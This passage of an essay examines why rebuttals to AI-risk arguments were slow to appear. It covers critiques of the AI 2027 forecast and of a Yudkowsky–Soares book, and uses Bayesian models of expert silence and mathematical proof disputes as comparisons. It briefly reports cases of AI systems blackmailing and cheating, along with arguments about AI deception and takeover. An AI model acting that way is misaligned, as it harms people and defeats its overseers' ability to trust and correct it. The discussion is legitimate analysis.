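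That paper soon had critics too. One commenter doubted that running many copies of an AI researcher is like hiring many people, since the copies share blind spots. The co-author replied that hiring also has limits, because a lab that keeps recruiting has to accept less and less talented people. The commenter also noticed a misplaced decimal point, .082 instead of .82.

Effective altruists were slow to answer Thorstad's wider criticism of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. In a forum discussion, one participant said that people who knew the subject at first saw little that needed an answer and assumed that most readers would see the flaws in his arguments. By the time a reply seemed worthwhile, the few people who could have written it had mostly moved on to other work. Sceptics who ignored *Superintelligence* could give the same explanation.

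### A physicist's spare-time critique of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario came out in April 2025 with five research appendices and code. Eleven weeks later, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examined just one appendix, which forecast when AI could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The critique was nearly as long as the appendix.

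One of the forecast's two methods used the length of the tasks that AI could complete. In 2025, AI systems could do tasks that take a person 15 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which this length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

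The curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 45 months, whatever length it starts from. A Reddit user reran the forecast with a starting length of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the past data, and their predictions for when superhuman coders would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

titotal is a computational physicist who did all this without pay and claimed no expertise in AI. They had been "happy to dismiss this work" and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and they saw people base life decisions on it. That is a motivation gap closing. titotal had been waiting for time to prove the forecast wrong, not for another critic to volunteer, and began work when being ignored no longer seemed likely to stop the forecast from doing harm.

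Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published and posted a reply within five hours of publication. He and Kokotajlo admitted several mistakes and awarded titotal $500, equal to two and a half hours' pay at $200 an hour. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They called their model the least bad one available and challenged others to do better, but titotal had declined to offer an alternative, saying it would probably be shaky too.

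The bigger reward was approval from the people titotal was criticising. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the critique had 273 points on LessWrong, more than any of his own posts had received there. He thought its substance was excellent but complained about the word "bad" in the title and about standards he considered more suitable for physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, so a rough forecast is better than none. titotal's answer was to choose plans that work in many different futures.

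The economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as proof that arguments for AI doom need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that titotal's critique *was* peer review, and that forecasters get it by attracting attention: "You want peer review? Earn it with views." The online review was faster than the journal process for Thorstad's paper, which was accepted 16 months after the working paper came out.

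The forecasters did change their minds somewhat. Lifland wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) that he had moved his median date for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), he and his colleagues judged that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland added that his own guess of 2030 for superhuman coders now looked better than the old model's output of December 2028. The scenario has therefore been close to right about the pace of progress so far, but titotal had good reason to distrust the model behind it.

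The forecasters had wanted more criticism of this kind. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a concrete scenario was supposed to give others something definite to disagree with and build on. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, but he was disappointed by how little high-quality work followed. He also said that Peter Johnson had found problems with the model before titotal did, but "didn't write a big post about it". Johnson's comments helped the forecasters, but readers who relied on the forecast learned much less from them than from titotal's article.

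### Founders of an AI company answer a book

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. They would lose a great deal if governments acted on the claim that advanced AI will kill everyone, and they begin their essay by noting that critics accuse them of destroying the world. They complained that there was no standard argument to answer, and chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to one. Their reply came out about ten weeks after the book.

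Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that developers can't predict what an AI system will want, just as nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain very little of what its brain will learn. They think training is more like a human upbringing, because it adjusts every connection in an AI system directly. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to charge interest will very probably agree.

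They also reject the book's argument that people will get only one try because an AI system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to correct the mistake. They say there is a wide range between harmless and unstoppable systems. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, since nobody can simply switch it off but it can't take over the world. They expect developers to find and fix problems while AI passes through this range, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

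In both objections, Barnett and colleagues identify a step in the argument and explain why it fails. Their essay is less convincing about deception. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system's friendly behaviour is poor evidence of what it wants, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison the office. But we have known many colleagues and understand their motives fairly well, whereas nobody has experience of an AI system more capable than all of us, so they assume much of what they need to prove.

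The book's online appendix lists cases of blackmail and cheating by AI systems as signs of alien motives, and their reply to these has a similar problem. They say that such behaviour is rare and typically human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a very powerful system with human vices could be dangerous too.

Readers can check all of these points without trusting the people who made them. Because the founders have a stake in the outcome, the bigger concern is what they might have left out, such as the strongest evidence that developers are failing to fix the problems they find.

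Other critics of the book had no company to protect. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagreed with much of its argument, but wrote that the world should be doing a lot more to prevent an AI catastrophe and encouraged readers to get jobs in AI alignment. A long reply from the other side praised parts of this review, objected to what it described as invalid steps and outright falsehoods, and credited the blogger with readily acknowledging some of the errors. The Lawfare review called the book's thesis unproven, but it also stopped well short of dismissing the book.

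### Clear targets and rising stakes

The two quick rebuttals, by titotal and by Barnett and colleagues, each answered a single, definite text, which supports the complaint that critics had previously lacked one. But *Superintelligence* was also a definite text, and for years it received mostly thin replies. Thorstad began his paper about seven years after the book came out.

The later texts arrived when far more people were paying attention. A mistaken forecast matters more to a critic after a million people have visited its website, and an argument for stopping AI development matters more to a company when governments might act on it. Critics could also expect more readers by 2025, because the public was more interested in AI. The supply of rebuttals does seem to have risen with the stakes, although a handful of well-known examples can't show by how much.

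None of these critics described waiting for somebody else to write first, but people who wrote can't tell us much about why others didn't. The list also fits the version of the volunteer's dilemma in which volunteering is easier or more rewarding for some people than for others. Each of these critics had an advantage over most experts. Grace already knew the arguments, Thorstad had a salary for studying them, titotal builds computer models for a living, and the founders of Mechanize had a business to defend. Somebody without any of these advantages might still have hoped that one of these critics would write a rebuttal.

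People who believed the AI risk arguments paid for a surprising amount of the criticism. Effective altruists funded Thorstad's job, *AI 2027* paid titotal a bounty, and Open Philanthropy had earlier paid for contests and reviews. The AI industry, which would gain most from a successful rebuttal, contributed far less.

### Why AI companies didn't buy a rebuttal

The AI companies are the hardest case for the free-riding explanation. Olson expected that a group member with enough at stake would supply a public good alone, and a company that could lose billions of dollars to regulation has enough at stake. A 200-hour rebuttal would cost it about $40,000, a tiny fraction of what the rival political networks spent on a single congressional race in 2026.

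When several companies have large stakes, each might wait for another to pay. The investors and executives behind Leading the Future had already overcome this problem by pooling millions of dollars for elections to fight state regulation, even though doing so also benefits other AI companies. They could have pooled $40,000 for a rebuttal in the same way, so free-riding is a poor explanation if they didn't.

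The money went into election campaigns instead, while accounts with industry ties helped spread attacks on effective altruists and regulation. The essay by Barnett and colleagues comes closest to the rebuttal that Olson's argument predicts, and the founders of a small company wrote it themselves.

The industry may not have been able to get a good rebuttal, because the careful critics mostly reached conclusions that a lobbyist couldn't use. Grace ended her list by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Bentham's Bulldog wanted more people to work on preventing a catastrophe. A critic who persuades a legislator that the chance of human extinction is 5% instead of 50% has won an important argument, but a 5% chance is still an excellent reason to regulate.

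Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% would suit a lobbyist much better. But he also wants people who work on AI safety to pay more attention to military uses of AI and information theft by foreign governments, and he worries about the concentration of wealth and power. If a company invited him to testify against one kind of regulation, he might argue for another.

Alternatively, a careful rebuttal might not have helped the companies even if they could get one. Advertisements can reach voters before an election, whereas Thorstad's paper took years to receive a full reply. A careful rebuttal would also publicise the fears it answered, as Greenblatt pointed out.

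Paying for a rebuttal would also make it less persuasive. Readers of the Mechanize essay have an obvious reason to wonder about the motives behind it, and they would be more suspicious of a philosopher hired by an AI company to call AI safe. Advertising an existing paper avoids some of this suspicion. Thorstad's is free to read, and promoting it would have cost very little compared with a congressional race, so a campaign that wanted a careful rebuttal could have used it.

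The industry is also divided. The heads of several leading AI companies have warned that the technology could be catastrophic, and Anthropic gave money to the political network that wants tighter rules. Such a company can't easily publish an essay that calls its own chief executive's fears baseless. Investors are freer to publish one, but they need votes against particular bills, and a legislator with no opinion about superintelligence can still vote against a bill because it would be expensive or would help China.

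Both explanations are probably partly true, but it takes fewer assumptions to suppose that companies never wanted a rebuttal and spent the money on elections instead. A company that had tried and failed to get one would presumably have approached some critics, and those critics could say so.

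## How much silence shows once free-riding is allowed for

Karnofsky first took the experts' silence to mean that they had strong reasons not to worry, but later decided that they had no good answer. How much anyone can infer from their silence depends on how likely they were to stay silent anyway.

Suppose somebody could write a careful rebuttal of an argument, and let s be the chance that none appears, because of free-riding, weak academic credit or lack of interest. If nobody could write one, silence is certain. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, silence therefore multiplies by 1/s the odds that nobody could write a careful rebuttal.

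A reader who starts at 20% expects that nobody can rebut 20 out of 100 arguments, and all 20 will go unanswered. Somebody could rebut the other 80, but a share s of those will go unanswered too. In a volunteer's dilemma with ten experts, where the effort of writing a rebuttal is half of what the rebuttal is worth to each expert, the chance that nobody writes one is 0.46. If s = 0.46, about 37 of the 80 go unanswered. The reader then has 57 unanswered arguments, and nobody can rebut 20 of them, or 35%.

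| Chance of silence if somebody could write a rebuttal (s) | Unanswered arguments that somebody could rebut | Probability that nobody can rebut the argument, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 | 22% |
| 0.46 | 37 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 71% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured s for AI risk arguments, and the 20% is a starting point for someone who doubts them but isn't sure. Someone who started at 50% would end at 53%, 68% or 91%.

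An argument that nobody can rebut may still be wrong, as Zeno's was. If the 20% consists of a 10% chance that the argument is sound and a 10% chance that it has a flaw nobody can yet identify, silence raises both by the same proportion. At s = 0.1, both rise to 36%, so silence doesn't help the reader choose between them.

The reader must also have searched properly for rebuttals. Hanson's posts existed in 2008, but someone who had never heard of them would have seen no rebuttal. For that person, s is higher because it includes the chance that a rebuttal exists but hasn't reached them.

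### Ten years without an answer

Waiting alone can explain a slow reply but not a very long silence, because the figure of 0.46 is for a single decision. If experts who have an answer merely wait for one another, and each year is a fresh chance with the same odds, the probability of ten silent years is 0.46^10, or about 0.0004. A decade of silence would then raise the reader's probability that nobody has an answer from 20% to more than 99%.

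The result is very different if writing a rebuttal takes more effort than it is worth to any one expert. Then nobody is waiting for someone else to do it, and another year of silence barely changes the reader's estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody writes a rebuttal anyway, perhaps because they enjoy it. The probability of ten silent years is then 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and the reader's probability rises only from 20% to 22%.

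In practice the reader won't know which of these is true. If both are equally likely, the probability of ten silent years is about 0.45, and the 20% rises to 36%. After twenty silent years it would still be only 38%, because the first ten already make it very unlikely that the experts were just waiting for one another. The main remaining possibilities are that nobody can rebut the argument and that writing a rebuttal isn't worth anyone's while, and either would lead to more silence.

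All this assumes that the years are independent, which is doubtful. An expert who found AI risk boring in 2015 probably still did in 2016, so ten years of silence may be closer to one decision than to ten.

Experts' decisions may also depend on each other. If 500 experts each have a 1% chance of writing and decide independently, the chance that none of them writes is under 1%, and silence would raise the 20% to 97%. But if there is also a 30% chance that the whole field finds the subject too embarrassing to write about, the chance of silence is about 30%, and silence would raise the 20% only to 45%.

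### A claimed proof that lasted less than a week

Mathematics provides a rough check on these numbers, because many capable people want to know whether a claimed proof of a famous conjecture is right. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar circulated a 103-page paper claiming to prove that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Whether the two differ is one of the best-known problems in computer science.

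The computer scientist Richard Lipton discussed Deolalikar's paper on his blog on 8 August, in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP* (Lipton 2010). He explained that the paper relied on a theorem that Moshe Vardi and Neil Immerman had proved in the 1980s, which shows that a certain logical language describes exactly the problems in P. Four days later, Lipton published a letter from Immerman in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*. Immerman's main objection was that Deolalikar had misused the logical language, so the paper dealt with a much weaker class than P. When Lipton wrote *The P≠NP Proof Is One Week Old* on 15 August, he knew of nobody who disputed this.

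The experts didn't leave checking the proof to one another. According to Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, a dozen or so top researchers dropped their other projects for a week to examine the paper. Scientific American's *Million-dollar problem cracked?* reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the $1 million prize for solving the problem if Deolalikar won it. Aaronson was confident that the proof was wrong, but his promise also gave him a strong financial reason to care whether it was.

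It helped that nobody had to write the whole rebuttal. People posted partial observations on Lipton's blog, where others could correct them or build on them, so a critic with two hours to spare could contribute something useful. Someone working alone on a long argument for that long can usually write only a short dismissal.

In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson thanked the people who had found the flaws, but warned that such "heroic effort" wouldn't scale if similar claims arrived several times a year. So even for a famous problem, s would rise as claims became more common.

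Deolalikar didn't concede immediately. Hardly anyone needed another rebuttal by the time an anonymous commenter, in the discussion under Lipton's *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later*, suggested treating the claim as withdrawn because he hadn't circulated a corrected manuscript.

### A claimed proof that took five years to answer in public

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6 and c is larger than d. According to the conjecture, c is rarely much larger than d. More precisely, for any exponent above 1, c exceeds d raised to that exponent in only finitely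 many cases.

Mathematicians were eager to know whether Mochizuki's proof worked, but checking it was a miserable job. The papers were long, full of new terminology, and relied on years of his earlier work. Motherboard's *Mathematicians Closer to Understanding Epic 400 Page Proof* pointed out that a checker had to commit to the theory for years even though it might be wrong. Critics also risked being told that they hadn't understood it. In a 2014 report that Motherboard quotes, Mochizuki called nearly every other researcher in his field a "complete novice" in the theory who was not qualified to judge it.

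Some thought the work wasn't theirs to do. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, wrote that someone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no responsibility to try to understand it. Many experts who ignore AI risk arguments probably feel the same way, which isn't unreasonable. But if so, their silence doesn't show whether they could find a flaw.

At least one reader reached the disputed step, Corollary 3.12, early on. A commenter called naf wrote under *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*, a post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog, that they had spent most of three months on the papers in 2013 and were shocked to find, on reaching the corollary, that "nothing is really proved". The commenter thought anyone who had learned the theory would find it psychologically hard to accept that they had wasted so much time.

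Other doubts stayed private for a different reason. According to Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word*, rumours spread that leading figures had become sceptical, and people tried to suppress them, partly out of respect for Mochizuki and partly in the hope that he was right. The independence assumption fails here because a hundred experts who are all being polite to the same colleague don't provide a hundred separate chances of a rebuttal.

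The silence ended in December 2017. *News about Mochizuki's claimed proof of abc*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes a false rumour that a journal had accepted the papers. Perhaps because of it, some number theorists published a criticism of Corollary 3.12 that had been circulating privately. One of them was Peter Scholze, who soon afterwards won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In a mailing-list exchange with Rodriguez Caballero, the computer scientist Tobias Nipkow quoted Scholze's complaint that the crucial step amounted to "And now the result follows".

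Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki. Inference (2019) reported that neither side convinced the other. That September, Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that "there is no proof" and that small changes wouldn't rescue the strategy. Quanta Magazine covered their report in *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) on the day they posted it, six years after Mochizuki released his papers.

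### What the two cases suggest about s

Both problems were famous, so a lack of interest can't explain why one answer took days and the other years. The main difference was how much a critic had to learn first. Immerman could check how Deolalikar had used Immerman's own theorem, while Mochizuki's readers needed months to reach the step that mattered. Deolalikar's critics could also expect other experts to recognise a mistake quickly, whereas Mochizuki's could expect an argument about whether they had understood him.

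Mochizuki's papers went five years without a public objection, then drew one in the sixth. If the chance of silence was the same every year, this suggests a yearly chance of about five in six. At that rate, s for AI risk arguments over the six years from 2014 to 2020 is about 0.33, which raises the reader's 20% to 43%. If AI risk arguments were as easy to check as Deolalikar's paper, six years of silence would be almost impossible unless nobody had an answer.

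One case is a very weak basis for a number, so the 43% is only a rough guide to the result a slow field produces. Both cases probably make s look too low, because they became well known partly through the people who objected, and a flawed proof that nobody read would never become a known example.

AI risk arguments are probably closer to Mochizuki's papers than to Deolalikar's. A philosopher can read *Superintelligence* without learning a new branch of mathematics, which should make a rebuttal quicker. But the arguments have no fixed wording, a critic can't point to a single corollary where they fail, and far fewer AI researchers wanted them checked than number theorists wanted the abc proof checked.

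### The abc dispute in December 2026

The objection by Scholze and Stix didn't end the dispute. A journal published Mochizuki's papers in 2021. Two years later, Nobuo Kawakami offered $1 million for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory. Project LANA (2026), a team of a little over ten people trying to express the disputed step in the proof-checking language Lean, had not reached a final verdict by July 2026.

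The team did find a definite problem in the claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The proof requires two ways of constructing the same quantity to agree, and the team could neither find a proof of this in the papers nor supply one. The members couldn't agree whether the papers prove the conjecture, though many thought the papers contain no proof that a computer could check. The team left open whether the proof had a gap or the members had failed to understand it.

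They were also not persuaded by Scholze and Stix's reason. Scholze and Stix had drawn a diagram in which two routes between the same points should give the same number, but don't. Correcting for the difference would make the final result too weak to prove the conjecture. Project LANA agreed with all of that, but didn't think Mochizuki's argument had to follow the diagram. In its view, the mismatch "does not, by itself, establish a defect" in his strategy.

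Mathematicians read this report in different ways. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, thought it confirmed a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had located one, and called the published papers "a proof with a gap". A commenter, Wolfgang Keller, objected that Project LANA had explained why its conclusion about the gap differed from Scholze and Stix's. Kirti Joshi had already argued in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) that the proof is incomplete, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to say the structures it needs can't exist. Mochizuki defends the proof, and in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) he reported preliminary work on formalizing the disputed step in Lean.

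Few outsiders are still trying to settle whether the proof is correct. Woit wrote that he had stopped consulting experts, largely because they had long ago told him that the proof was a waste of time and they wouldn't engage with it any more. Their silence now isn't evidence for the proof, because most of them think someone has already answered it.

On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with much help from the AI model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported the next day that he had released only the statements of the results, with the proofs to follow. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with Claude, had passed checking less than three weeks earlier, so there is good reason to expect a proof of abc as well. That proof would show that the conjecture is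 true, but Mochizuki's argument for it could still be faulty.

### When there are a few rebuttals and people dispute them

The calculation with s applies only to silence, but since about 2020 there have been a small number of careful rebuttals, such as those by Grace and Thorstad, which some readers find convincing and others don't. Believers may see these as failed attempts, while sceptics may see them as proof that the argument was always flawed. How much this mixed record counts as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the argument were sound, compared with how likely it would be if the argument were flawed.

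Suppose that, if nobody can rebut the argument, there is a 60% chance that able critics will still produce a few plausible but mistaken replies. If somebody can rebut it, suppose there is a 50% chance that the replies so far will be good but disputed, and a 50% chance of either silence or a decisive refutation. Seeing disputed replies then multiplies the odds that nobody can rebut the argument by 0.6/0.5, which raises the reader's probability from 20% to 23%. If the two chances were 30% and 60% instead, the reader's probability would fall to 11%. It isn't obvious which pair is closer to the truth, so the existence of disputed rebuttals alone should change most readers' estimates very little.

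Free-riding still affects the result, because checking whether a rebuttal succeeds is also a public good. Project LANA held its first intensive meeting in February 2025 and was still studying one step of one proof 17 months later. Thorstad's paper went more than two and a half years without a full reply. A dispute that is unresolved because nobody has checked is much weaker evidence than one that remains unresolved after a serious attempt to settle it.

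Readers can now learn more from looking at the step each critic disputes than from counting critics. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to take power permanently, and Thorstad gave 0.5%. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should use the average, about 20%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the overall risk falls from about 5% to 2.6%. It would still be 2.6% if Thorstad had put the step at zero. A rebuttal that a reader gives an even chance of being right can therefore at most halve the estimate.

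Thorstad also gave a probability of 0.1%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful. Averaging those figures too would halve the risk again, to about 1.3%, but only if whether he is right about one step is independent of whether he is right about the other. A reader who thinks he is either right about both or wrong about both should stay at 2.6%.
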